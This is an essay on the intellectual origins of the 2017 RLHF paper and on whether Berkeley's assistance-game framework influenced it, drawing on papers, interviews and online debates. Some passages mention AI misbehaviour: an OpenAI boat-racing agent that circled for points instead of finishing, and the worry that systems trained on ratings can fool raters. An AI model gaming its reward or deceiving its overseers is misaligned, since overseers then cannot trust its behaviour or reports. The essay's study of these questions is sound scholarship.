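In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues based their case for the framework mainly on this kind of planning. They compare reward learning, in which one module works out what the human wants and another acts on the result, with assistance, in which a single module does both. Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that the advantages come from combining the two, because a plan can then depend on what the agent expects to learn later. He said the general idea wasn't new, and credited the work of Fern's group and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

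If the person in the earlier example is away for an hour, the machine can either finish A now or do the preparation that A and B share and ask when the person returns. The second plan is worth 0.9. An agent with a fixed average reward gains nothing by waiting, because its expected reward from A is 0.6 either way, and it will finish A immediately if waiting reduces the reward.

Measured this way, the 2017 method is a clear case of reward learning, because it keeps the reward model and the policy separate.

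Shah qualified this contrast. In his account, assistance describes what a finished system does, while learning from human feedback describes how people train it, so human feedback could be used to train a system that behaves like an assistant. Although the algorithm has no specific provision for asking questions, the 2017 method might have produced an agent that asks them if the Atari controls had included a button for doing so and raters had preferred clips in which the agent pressed it at sensible moments.

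### A teacher on the other side

The human player in an assistance game chooses her signals for their effect on the robot. The instructions given to the 2017 contractors largely ruled this out. They were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, and the Atari raters were told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Someone trying to teach the agent would want to know how it got there and what it had already learned.

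Raters did some teaching anyway, as when those for Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking. But the method fitted the reward model as though they valued that progress for its own sake. The model could not represent a person who prefers a clip because of what the agent will learn from that choice.

This omission also has an advantage. If two players can agree on anything in advance, they have a better strategy than honest comparison. The human can ignore the clips and use "left" and "right" as the zeros and ones of a code that spells out her reward function. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell discussed a similar case, in which a person in a tiny maze could use steps to the left and right to transmit arbitrarily complicated preferences in binary. Such codes carry far more information than ordinary behaviour, but if the robot decodes them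 wrongly, there is no limit to how badly it may act. It could even minimise what the person wants. Imitation carries less information, but its failures are less severe, because people usually do things that at least resemble what they want.

The same reasoning favours honest comparisons. A contractor who picks the clip in which better things happen plays the game poorly compared with the optimal solution, but is a much safer source of information than one who follows a code.

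### Many kinds of feedback, one formula

Comparisons are one of many ways to learn what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that most of these fit a single formula. They treat any piece of human behaviour as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A "grounding function" $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot might do, and the probability of a choice rises exponentially with the reward of that behaviour:

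$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the options are two video clips, with each clip standing for itself and $\beta$ equal to 1, the result is the preference formula of the 2017 paper without its allowance for random answers.

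An off switch is a less obvious example. Switching a robot off corresponds to choosing what it has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it on corresponds to choosing what it was about to do. Suppose standing still is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −2, because the robot is about to knock something over. With $\beta = 1$, the person switches it off with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The robot can infer the reward from being switched off, just as it would from a comparison.

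Jeon and colleagues apply the same treatment to demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions, reward and punishment, and even the state of a room. For example, if the shoes by the door are in a neat row, someone probably wanted them that way. A few of the original methods need some modification to fit, but comparisons don't, and Jeon and colleagues call them perhaps the most obvious case.

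Their formula covers only one side of an assistance game. It specifies how the robot should interpret what people do, but not how it should act while it is still unsure. Anca Dragan had co-written the 2016 paper on assistance games, but in this survey she and her co-authors discuss the 2017 method under comparisons, after earlier work on selecting and generating the pairs to compare. They credit the method with using deep networks for the reward.

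### An assistance game at scale

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that the games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has more than $10^{400}$. In their game, an assistant helps someone build a house without knowing what it should look like. The house is built in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The reward is 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one.

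Laidlaw's team first modeled the human builder with a fixed program trained to imitate people. Shah's group had shown that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is a single-agent problem with a hidden goal. Laidlaw's team therefore tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

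AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, with a neural network that also predicts rewards and the human's next actions. It uses these predictions to search through possible futures. The table gives averages over 1,000 test runs with houses the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
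|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real people needed. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human, and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and supervised fine-tuning. It learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

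This is the behaviour that the theory predicts and the 2017 agent lacks. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, therefore present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. They argue that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, whereas an assistant whose success depends on the person's actual goal has nothing to gain from fooling anyone. They are comparing ways of solving the problem, so their argument is consistent with the 2017 paper's remark that the problem itself is an assistance game.

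But Laidlaw's team could easily write down the reward in their Minecraft game once the goal was known, because a program can count how many blocks are still wrong. They could therefore draw goals from a collection of houses and train the assistant on the true reward. Christiano's team couldn't do this for backflips, because no such collection exists. An assistance game also needs a model of how people behave, and Laidlaw's team acknowledge that an assistant with a poor model may do badly with real users.

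In 2017 the assistance-game framework defined the problem precisely, but it offered no algorithm that could have handled Atari. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, about a decade after the framework was introduced.

### From "is an instance of" to "comes from"

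The 2017 setting is an assistance game, but that doesn't show that the 2017 method came from assistance games, because methods older than the framework, which was published in 2016, also fit it. TAMER, in which a person presses buttons to signal approval, fits the definition about as well as the 2017 method does, and Knox and Stone published it in 2008. Classic inverse reinforcement learning dates from 2000 or earlier, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive it as the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates expertly.

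Classifying the method as an assistance game is weak evidence that it derived from work on assistance games, because the framework covers demonstrations, comparisons, off switches and tidy shoes, and so includes nearly any method that learns from people. Suppose, for illustration, that every method derived from assistance games fits the classification, and so do nine in ten of the methods developed independently. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that this method derived from assistance games should then raise that estimate to about 22%.

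Features more specific to assistance games would be better evidence that the method came from them. If the 2017 agent had kept probabilities over reward functions and used them to decide when to ask, or if its model of the rater had allowed for teaching, its design would be hard to explain without assistance games or something very like them. The agent has none of these features, which is some evidence against the framework as a source of the method. The evidence is not decisive, because researchers who started from assistance games in 2016 could not have solved them at the scale of Atari, and might have dropped the same features to get something that worked.

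People who value the framework can reply that this overlooks its purpose. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning their simplest case. The usual mathematics of AI takes the objective as given, whereas assistance games model the person who has the objective and the limited channel through which she can communicate it. He argued that this lets researchers study things engineers already do informally, such as adjusting a recommender system when it neglects something users care about.

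Without the general problem, it would be much harder to see what the 2017 agent leaves out, or that its averaging is right after the feedback ends and wasteful before. A framework can make this contribution to an existing method even if the method's inventors didn't use it. Hadfield-Menell himself said that the theory can suggest what to aim for in a safe interaction with an advanced system, but that it doesn't directly provide a recipe for building one.

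## What the authors said later, and whom they worked beside

Since 2017 the authors have discussed their paper in announcements, interviews and online exchanges. They have talked mostly about why they did the work and whether they expected it to succeed, and much less about where the algorithm came from. Nearly all of these comments come from Christiano and Leike, with a few from Amodei. Legg and Martic co-signed DeepMind's announcement. Brown signed neither laboratory's announcement, and the conference version of the paper lists him at Google Brain.

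### June 2017

In OpenAI's announcement, Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray begin with safety. They write that a slightly wrong goal function can lead to dangerous behaviour, so one step towards safe AI is to stop asking people to write goal functions. They say that others had already explored machine learning with human feedback, and describe their own work as scaling it up. The paper also presents safety as the motive and earlier research as the source of the approach.

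In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues present the paper as the first result of a collaboration between the two laboratories on technical safety. They say a central question in the field is how people can tell a system what they want it to do and what they don't. For background, they link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 preprint that Amodei and Christiano had co-written. Neither announcement mentions assistance games or approval-directed agents, but this means little because public announcements rarely go into intellectual history. The link does show that the DeepMind authors thought the preprint set out the reasons for the work.

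The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that harder tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, would need more human feedback and could become expensive. Amodei's comment to the reporter was about reducing supervision, the problem Christiano had written about in 2015 and the two of them had written about together in 2016.

The same month, a reader who had worked on the mathematics of decision theory wrote online that he admired the paper but disliked its long list of network settings, which he called "black magic". He asked how much of the list one could work out from first principles. Christiano replied that this didn't matter much if the goal was to turn AI that works into AI that works and does what we want, because the settings can be copied from the AI that works. Amodei added that they had explicitly followed this method,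 taking a typical reinforcement learning system with standard settings and adding human feedback while changing as little else as possible. The exceptions were a stronger incentive to explore and a few settings for the reward model.

These remarks are unusually good evidence because the two men made them within weeks of the preprint, years before anyone argued about who deserved credit for RLHF. In them, the men describe a project that added to existing deep reinforcement learning rather than one that began with a theory and looked for an algorithm.

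They also offer an explanation for why the 2017 agent lacks some features. An agent that plans around its own uncertainty about the reward, as a good player of an assistance game does, needs a different kind of learning algorithm. A team that wanted to keep the algorithm unchanged would have omitted such planning even if it had assistance games in mind from the start. This weakens the missing features as evidence against the framework's influence.

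### Christiano's reasons

Christiano gave his fullest account in January 2023. He wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to train a model to produce actions that people rate highly. People would rate each action, perhaps with help from AI systems, by how much they expected to like its consequences. He contrasted this with attempts to formalise human values or notions such as low impact.

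He expected problems with simple versions of the strategy. People may be unable to judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was interested in two remedies. In iterated amplification, people use AI systems to help supervise the training of more capable ones. In adversarial training, developers search for situations where a system misbehaves and train it on those.

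But before 2017, Christiano recalled, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, weren't interested in these difficulties because they thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons. If someone took three seconds to score each step of a 50-million-step Atari run, for example, the scoring would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Christiano couldn't test his remedies either, since they all involved learning from expensive feedback. He worked on RLHF to make such tests possible and to give other people a reason to care about them.

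When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using synthetic feedback, in which a program answers the questions. This would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical number of answers. His manager, Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. Many of the published experiments still use a synthetic rater, which fits this story.

Christiano's original plan is also a small piece of evidence that the project did not start from assistance games. His program would only have reported which of two clips scored higher, without trying to teach the agent anything, so it needed nothing from the theory of how a person should teach a machine.

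Other parts of Christiano's account can be checked against his 2015 blog posts, which already contain the concern about cost and most of the outline of the method. He also wrote that he had meant to move on to language models by mid-2018 and to build a first version of amplification by the end of that year, though he admitted that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The running example in his 2015 post on feedback was already a system that answers questions in ordinary language, which suggests that he was not just reading an interest in language models back into his plans after chatbots made RLHF famous.

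Christiano dated his first post on the topic to 2015, although his essay on approval-directed agents is from 2014. He may have misremembered, but more likely he didn't count the essay, because it is about what an agent should aim for, while the 2015 posts are about how to train one on limited feedback. If so, he saw the posts as the direct forerunners of the 2017 paper and the essay as a more distant one. Still, his description of the strategy, in which people rate actions by their expected consequences, is very close to the essay's definition of approval.

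### A history written during an argument

Christiano wrote this account to defend himself. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and some people concerned about AI safety argued that RLHF had done more harm than good. They said it made AI systems more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones, or that it hid faults that would otherwise have forced developers to look for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that the effect on the pace of AI was small, and guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

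Two claims in his history helped this defence. The first is that he worked on RLHF for the sake of safety, which the 2015 posts support, since he wrote them before there was anything to defend. The second is that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. If so, he can't have accelerated AI much, but he also can't have contributed much that was unique. A critic objected that people had earlier justified work on RLHF by saying it might not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do it eventually.

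He repeated the claim that year in a friendlier setting. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him how to find theoretical problems that turn out to matter in practice, using RLHF as the example. Christiano said RLHF wasn't a very hard case. He added that the method was very simple compared with many things, that it was a natural step people would probably have taken at some point, and that his work had mostly made it happen sooner.

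The parallel work of Sadigh's group and the Deep TAMER team in 2017 supports Christiano's claim that the idea was a natural one. If he is right, the method needs no special source, and searching for one matters less. The method's origin is also harder to trace, because researchers rarely record how they came to an idea that seemed obvious to them.

Christiano's account doesn't mention assistance games. The omission is almost no evidence about where the method came from, because he also leaves out Akrour, Wilson and Daniel, whom the paper credits by name. He was explaining why he did the work, so he had no need to list predecessors. The omission is stronger evidence about his motive, because he wrote about his reasons at length for readers who would have recognised the framework and didn't include it.

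The version of the preprint dated a month later, however, describes the method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The authors evidently accepted that classification, whenever they wrote the paragraph, so the omission should not be taken as a denial of any connection.

### Leike's route

Interviewers often introduce Christiano as the inventor of RLHF. The notes to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, for example, say that he invented it while leading alignment work at OpenAI. But when Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Leike in 2023 whether he or OpenAI had come up with the method, Leike first said yes, then corrected himself and said that a lot of different people had probably invented it. He said earlier researchers had done reinforcement learning from human feedback in various forms, though without deep learning and mostly as proofs of concept. He,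 Christiano and Amodei had "all independently came to the conclusion that this is the way to go", and then they collaborated.

"Independently" can't be strictly true of all three by 2017, because Amodei and Christiano had already proposed learned reward models together in their 2016 preprint. They may have first reached the idea separately, but they were working on it together before the project began.

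The claim is more plausible for Leike. In Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says he became interested in the safety of advanced AI around 2012, while reading online during his master's degree. He then wrote a doctoral thesis on AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI appealed to him because nobody knew at the time what advanced AI would look like, and he wanted results that would hold regardless. Two successes of deep reinforcement learning, DeepMind's Atari agent and its Go program AlphaGo, changed his mind. He wanted to work on the technology that seemed promising, but his theoretical tools were of little use there, so he turned to experiments. When an agent's states and actions can be listed in a table, researchers can use theory to work out how long learning will take. When the agent has to approximate,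 even a simple linear approximation can fail completely in an example with two states.

Leike's interest in safety began two years before Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents and four years before assistance games, so neither can have first prompted it. His background in AIXI may also explain why he turned to rewards in particular. AIXI specifies how to act well when the environment and the reward signal are given, but leaves open where the reward should come from. Leike doesn't draw this connection himself, but his 2016 paper on agents that can see their reward only by accepting a penalty is a step toward that question.

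Leike's earliest comments on the 2017 paper are in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He must have given it in 2017, because he describes the paper as just released and the previous year as the year of AlphaGo. He says the method would help in the short term with tasks that are like the backflip but useful. He says the longer-term question was what objective to give a machine with general intelligence, and that the paper was a small step towards learning what humans value, or what the owner of a household robot would want it to do.

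A Berkeley researcher could have said the same about assistance games. But Leike explains the worry behind it with what he calls the classical scenario, in which a powerful machine is given an objective that is easy to specify and delivers what people specified instead of what they wanted. Bostrom, Russell and many others had already described that scenario, so the shared language suggests a shared concern rather than a particular framework. When Wiblin asks what was new in the paper, Leike describes the three processes of the training loop and does not mention a theory of cooperation. He also hoped for richer kinds of feedback, such as saying that one part of a video looks good and another part bad.

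### What Leike expected, and what he compared it with

Christiano told Patel that the method looked good on paper and that such things mostly work out. Leike was less sure at the time. In July 2023 he told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he had thought there was a reasonable chance they wouldn't get it to work in a reasonable time. His main reason was that the method resembled generative adversarial networks, which were hard to train. Both use one neural network to train another, which can fail in many ways. Deep reinforcement learning was also unreliable, which added to the risk.

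The two recollections are compatible. An idea can be obvious even when people doubt it will work, and Christiano himself called the outcome surprisingly successful. But Leike's doubts weaken the argument that RLHF was bound to come soon, because other researchers could have had the same idea, shared his doubts, and worked on something else.

Christiano's post on reward engineering and Ho and Ermon's imitation method had both drawn on adversarial networks, the technique to which this second author compared the project six years later. He was describing a similarity and not an influence, but his comparison fits the other evidence that deep imitation learning partly influenced the design.

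By 2018 Leike and several colleagues at DeepMind had turned the approach into a research programme called reward modeling, and in the 2019 interview he explains its central claim that evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it. He can tell whether a video shows a backflip, although he can't do one. To show why goals matter, he describes two machines that did something no human would do. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked strange but was brilliant. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI agent circled in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Only AlphaGo was pursuing the right goal. Leike concludes that people should communicate goals to machines and leave the methods to them, since the machine might then do better than any human, which he says is impossible with imitation or inverse reinforcement learning.

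That is a fair claim about imitation but too strong for inverse reinforcement learning, because a system that watches a mediocre chess player and correctly infers that the player wants to win could go on to play much better. Inferring the goal is the hard part, as Christiano had argued before 2017. Leike and Christiano preferred direct judgments to inferred goals for somewhat different reasons. Leike wanted agents that could surpass their teachers, and Christiano doubted that anyone could model human error well enough.

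Leike had an opportunity in that interview to connect his work with assistance games. The host listed several organisations' approaches, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley, and asked how he saw the landscape. Leike described his own approach and said that safety researchers should take part in building advanced AI, because theoretical work that informs the choice of algorithms won't be enough. He neither claimed nor rejected a link to the Berkeley framework. His silence is slightly more significant than the others because the host had named the framework, but people who are asked about a whole field often describe only their own work.

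### Who could have told whom

The authors also had plenty of opportunity to pick up ideas in conversations that no citation records. Christiano took his doctorate in the theory group at the University of California, Berkeley, finishing in 2017 according to AXRP, so he was a student at Russell's university when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games there. Pieter Abbeel, one of those colleagues, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

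Leike worked with a different group of people. He told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind and OpenAI had only just started collaborating on safety. Before joining DeepMind, he had a short postdoctoral position at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre for research on long-term risks, and he stayed affiliated with it afterwards. Owain Evans, one of his co-authors on the 2016 paper about costly rewards, also worked there. During his doctorate, Leike had collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California on a problem in game theory. That institute's 2016 research agenda cites Christiano's posts, so Leike had collaborators who knew Christiano's ideas well.

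| Contact | What could have passed | Sign of it in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's doctorate at Berkeley, until 2017 | Assistance games | None in the early preprint; a paragraph in the current one |
| Abbeel at OpenAI, 2016–2017 | Assistance games, deep reinforcement learning | The learning algorithm for the robots, which he had helped develop |
| Amodei and Christiano's joint preprint, 2016 | Learned rewards, cheaper supervision | Citations, and a similar path from simulated control to Atari |
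| Leike's work with Evans and Krueger, 2016 | Ways to choose which rewards to observe | A citation for a better rule, which the team left to future work |
| Leike's work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Christiano's posts | None |

The first two contacts add little. They show that the OpenAI authors could have heard about assistance games, which was never in doubt, since Amodei and Christiano cited the framework in the month it appeared. There is no sign that they used it, such as an early draft, an email or a recollection that a conversation with someone at Berkeley had changed the design. Abbeel's presence is especially ambiguous, because the robot experiments use his work on deep reinforcement learning.

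Being at the same university is even weaker evidence of influence. The theory group studies the mathematics of computation, while Russell's group works on AI, and many groups at a large university seldom meet. Christiano had also been writing about human approval for two years before the assistance-game paper appeared, so if ideas did pass between him and Russell's group, they could have gone in either direction.

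The exchange between Amodei and Christiano, by contrast, is on record. They wrote a shared research plan in 2016 and followed something close to it a year later, when they worked at the same organization and one managed the other.

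## What others have claimed about the influence of assistance games

No researcher of standing appears to have claimed that Christiano's team would have built something else, or nothing, without assistance games. People close to the Berkeley group have made weaker claims. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have said that their papers helped make AI safety respectable in mainstream AI research, which might give Berkeley some credit for the agenda behind the 2017 paper. Both have also said that assistance games describe what other people are doing, whatever those people intended. Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, has said that the framework predicted the kind of assistant that companies later built.

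If the paper was part of Berkeley's research agenda, Berkeley would be one source of its motivation. An accurate description of the paper is only a later interpretation, and a correct prediction doesn't show influence, because people can predict things they didn't cause.

### Russell and Hadfield-Menell

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 and directs it. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which he wrote with the center's staff, contrasts two models of AI. In the "standard model", a machine pursues a fixed objective from its designers. In the center's new model, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what future they prefer, and it treats human behaviour as evidence. Assistance games are one way to express this model mathematically.

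The 2017 method partly meets these standards. Its designers gave the agent no fixed objective, and people kept supplying information about what they wanted throughout training. But Russell also wants people to supply that information while the machine is in use, whereas the 2017 raters stopped when training ended. The agent's uncertainty about its goal also had almost no effect on how it acted. One could call the method an early success for the new model, or the standard model with a better way of specifying the objective.

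Russell makes the descriptive claim in the same document, where he writes that the center has shown formally that many settings explored by other safety groups "can be understood within the assistance-game framework". He doesn't name the groups there or say that they knew the framework. The claim is correct for the 2017 setting, with the small adjustments that the formal comparison required, and Christiano and his co-authors accept it in the current preprint.

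Russell makes a more ambitious claim about the agenda. He believes the center's papers "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI". He explains that the center sent most of them to the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted the new model to become normal practice and not stay within a small AI safety community. That respectability could have helped the 2017 paper even if its authors took nothing from Berkeley, because they also wanted a mainstream conference to accept work with a safety motive.

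Hadfield-Menell made a similar claim to Filan in 2021, about a paper called "The Off-Switch Game". In this game a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose that the plan is worth 2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and that only the person knows which. Going ahead is worth 0.4 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, it is still worth

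$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.0$$

A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking a person, and would do worse by asking if the person could make mistakes. The robot's incentive to accept oversight therefore comes from its uncertainty about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell said the paper grew out of an earlier paper by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, and out of Russell's conversations with AI researchers about existential risk, in which the question of switching a machine off kept coming up. When Filan asked whether the paper had persuaded its opponents, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really", since they had moved on to other concerns. But he added that few AI researchers knew much about the risks in 2015, and that the subject had since become less of a taboo, "arguably as a result of this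 paper and things like it".

That is a plausible history of the field, but it is hard to test because "things like it" could include Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It explains the 2017 paper less well. Leike and Christiano had both taken up the subject by 2014, so neither needed "The Off-Switch Game" to persuade him. A more respectable field might have helped them get time and money for the project, but neither has said that it did.

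Hadfield-Menell's account also shows ideas coming to Berkeley from the safety community, which Soares and his colleagues were writing for and Russell wanted to reach beyond. When Filan mentioned that Christiano talks about corrigibility a lot, Hadfield-Menell compared his own model with that of Soares's group and made no claim about influence on or from Christiano.

He had good opportunities in that interview to connect his framework with RLHF. Asked about later work on this line of thinking, he described nine papers, nearly all of them his own, and didn't include the 2017 paper. Asked what someone who builds deep learning systems should do differently, he said that a large language model might have trillions of parameters while people make only hundreds of decisions about its data. He thought this imbalance was part of why it was hard to get such models to write what people want. He contrasted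 them with search engines, whose companies pay many human raters to say what a good result is. This is close to an argument for RLHF, but he mentioned neither the method nor the 2017 paper.

If he had believed that RLHF came from his own work, the interview would have been a natural place to say so. His silence would be stronger evidence if he had given the interview after ChatGPT appeared, because in June 2021 few people outside the field had heard of RLHF and there was little credit to claim. The same applies to Russell's document, which dates from April 2022.

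The best case for Berkeley's influence therefore rests on the team's known contacts with the framework and with Abbeel. The framework might have affected how the team thought about the project without leaving a trace in the algorithm, but the algorithm would also show no trace if the team had ignored the framework.

### Shah's comment of 2023

The most informative statement from someone associated with the center came out of a 2023 argument about the sources linked in a critic's online post. The critic wrote that Russell's research on assistance games was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and linked to writings by Shah and by Alex Turner, another safety researcher. Daniel Filan, who was also a student of Russell's, followed the links. Turner's led to a page of short posts, where the only relevant item Filan could find was a comment that criticised the framework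 but didn't call it irrelevant. Shah's led to reviews of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and several research papers, one of which combined the framework with deep reinforcement learning.

Shah then replied that it wasn't accurate to say he saw assistance games as mostly irrelevant to deep learning. The passage in his review that came closest to saying so paraphrased Russell's view that AI needed to change completely, away from fixed reward functions that programmers write. Shah pointed out that this change had since happened through RLHF, "for which a lot of early work was done at CHAI", and thought this reflected well on Russell.

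This is the strongest statement in Berkeley's favour, but Shah didn't say that the early work was about assistance games or that it came before the 2017 paper. The center had existed for only about a year when that paper appeared. Some Berkeley work on learning from people fits his description because it is early compared with ChatGPT, but it wasn't a source of the 2017 method. Sadigh and Dragan's paper on comparing car trajectories came out a month after the preprint, and Dragan's survey of feedback types with Jeon and Milli came out in 2020.

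Shah then distinguished what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from how to get it to do that, which deep learning addresses. Researchers can therefore use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and several colleagues at the center had done.

He then called the form of the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard "very assistance-flavored" and said this looked like "a clear success of prediction at least". But he thought it "unlikely that CHAI's work on CIRL had much causal impact on this", and concluded that in hindsight the research looked less useful.

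The word "this" refers to the fact that companies built chatbots as helpers that respond to a user's requests, not to RLHF, which he had discussed several paragraphs earlier. He never mentioned the 2017 paper. Quoting him as saying either that assistance games had no influence on RLHF or that the center's theory led to it therefore goes beyond his words.

Still, Shah's doubt carries some weight. He had co-written papers on assistance games and was lowering his estimate of how useful that work had been, and by then he had worked at DeepMind for about two years. But he gave no evidence for his view, and he wasn't describing anything he had seen in 2017.

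Shah's praise for the prediction also needs qualification. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot would probably make it helpful whether or not anyone had written about assistance games, so the helpfulness of chatbots is little evidence for the theory. Better tests would be more specific predictions, such as that a system asks questions exactly when the answer is worth the trouble, or accepts being switched off because it is unsure of its goal. Shah didn't say that chatbots do these things. Christiano's early writing also fits the general prediction of helpful chatbots, since the question-answering system in his 2015 post is arguably closer to ChatGPT than a robot making paperclips is.

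Shah said he was mildly against further work on assistance games because he thought it was more urgent to figure out how to make a system do what it should.

### The critics

Filan also asked Turner directly, and Turner replied that he did think, "with moderate confidence", that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to deep learning. The original critic was therefore right about Turner's opinion, although the link didn't show it. Turner knew the Berkeley work, having written a paper with Hadfield-Menell on how to keep AI systems from causing side effects. Filan disagreed and thought modern deep learning could handle assistance games perfectly well. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw's team trained with neural networks two years later supports Filan's view, at least for a game whose goals a program can check.

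This dispute has little bearing on the origins of the 2017 method, because a theory's usefulness today does not show whether it influenced the method's development.

Another objection is more relevant. In a separate online exchange, one critic argued that assistance games leave out almost all of the difficulty. Nearly everything depends on how the machine should change its beliefs about the reward when a person does something, and in his view the framework moves that problem into a small box and then ignores it. In symbols, the machine applies Bayes' rule,

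$$P(\theta \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is what the person wants. The box is $P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$, a model of how people with different wishes would answer.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want backflips or height, and she chooses the left of two clips. The left clip scores 2 points higher than the right if she wants backflips and 2 points lower if she wants height. If she answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that she wants backflips rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the clips confused her and she guessed, it stays at 0.5. If she mixed up the buttons, it should fall to 0.12. The rules of the game are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine which conclusion the machine should draw.

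A defender of assistance games compared them to the rocket equation, which describes what a trip to the Moon requires but leaves nearly all of the work to be done. A critic answered that the rocket equation accounts for well over 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, while assistance games account for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of alignment. The defender conceded that a serious attempt would have about a 50% chance of failing because of such an objection, but thought the approach would still be well worth pursuing at those odds if there were no other objections.

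Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the methods of the time couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that matter in a truly advanced system. He thought the theory was more useful for identifying what to work on, such as better estimates of uncertainty about what people want.

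If the critics are right that assistance games leave the model of human choice unspecified, even a team that started from the framework in 2016 would have had to find that model elsewhere. Christiano and his colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula. Assistance games could have given them a reason to look for such a formula, but no basis for choosing a particular one.

### How histories of RLHF describe its origin

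Writers with no particular stake in assistance games have also traced the origins of RLHF, and their accounts differ a good deal. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) begin with systems that learned from human rewards, advice or criticism, including TAMER. They write that RLHF "in its modern guise has its origin" in preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour's group and Cheng's group introduced independently in 2011.

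This agrees with the credits in the 2017 paper. But the survey isn't a disinterested account. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the journal version of the work by Cheng's group, and he and his co-authors are giving part of the credit to their own field. The credit to Akrour's group is more reliable because Christiano's team gave it too.

Accounts of the paper's ancestry can also depend on how terms are defined. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that the 2017 paper calls its subject preference-based reinforcement learning, and that the term "RLHF" came into use in work from 2021 and 2022. Yet later writers often cite the paper as a founding work of RLHF. The new name makes it look like the start of a field, although its authors presented it as a continuation of earlier work. In 2020, Dragan's group used "preference-based reinforcement learning" only for methods that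 learn a policy directly from preferences. Under that definition, the 2017 method doesn't count as preference-based reinforcement learning, because it learns a reward first.

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues cite Christiano's earlier writing for introducing semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016, but not for approval-directed agents. They treat RLHF as a broad category that includes both semi-supervised and preference-based reinforcement learning. Their account of its origins doesn't mention assistance games.

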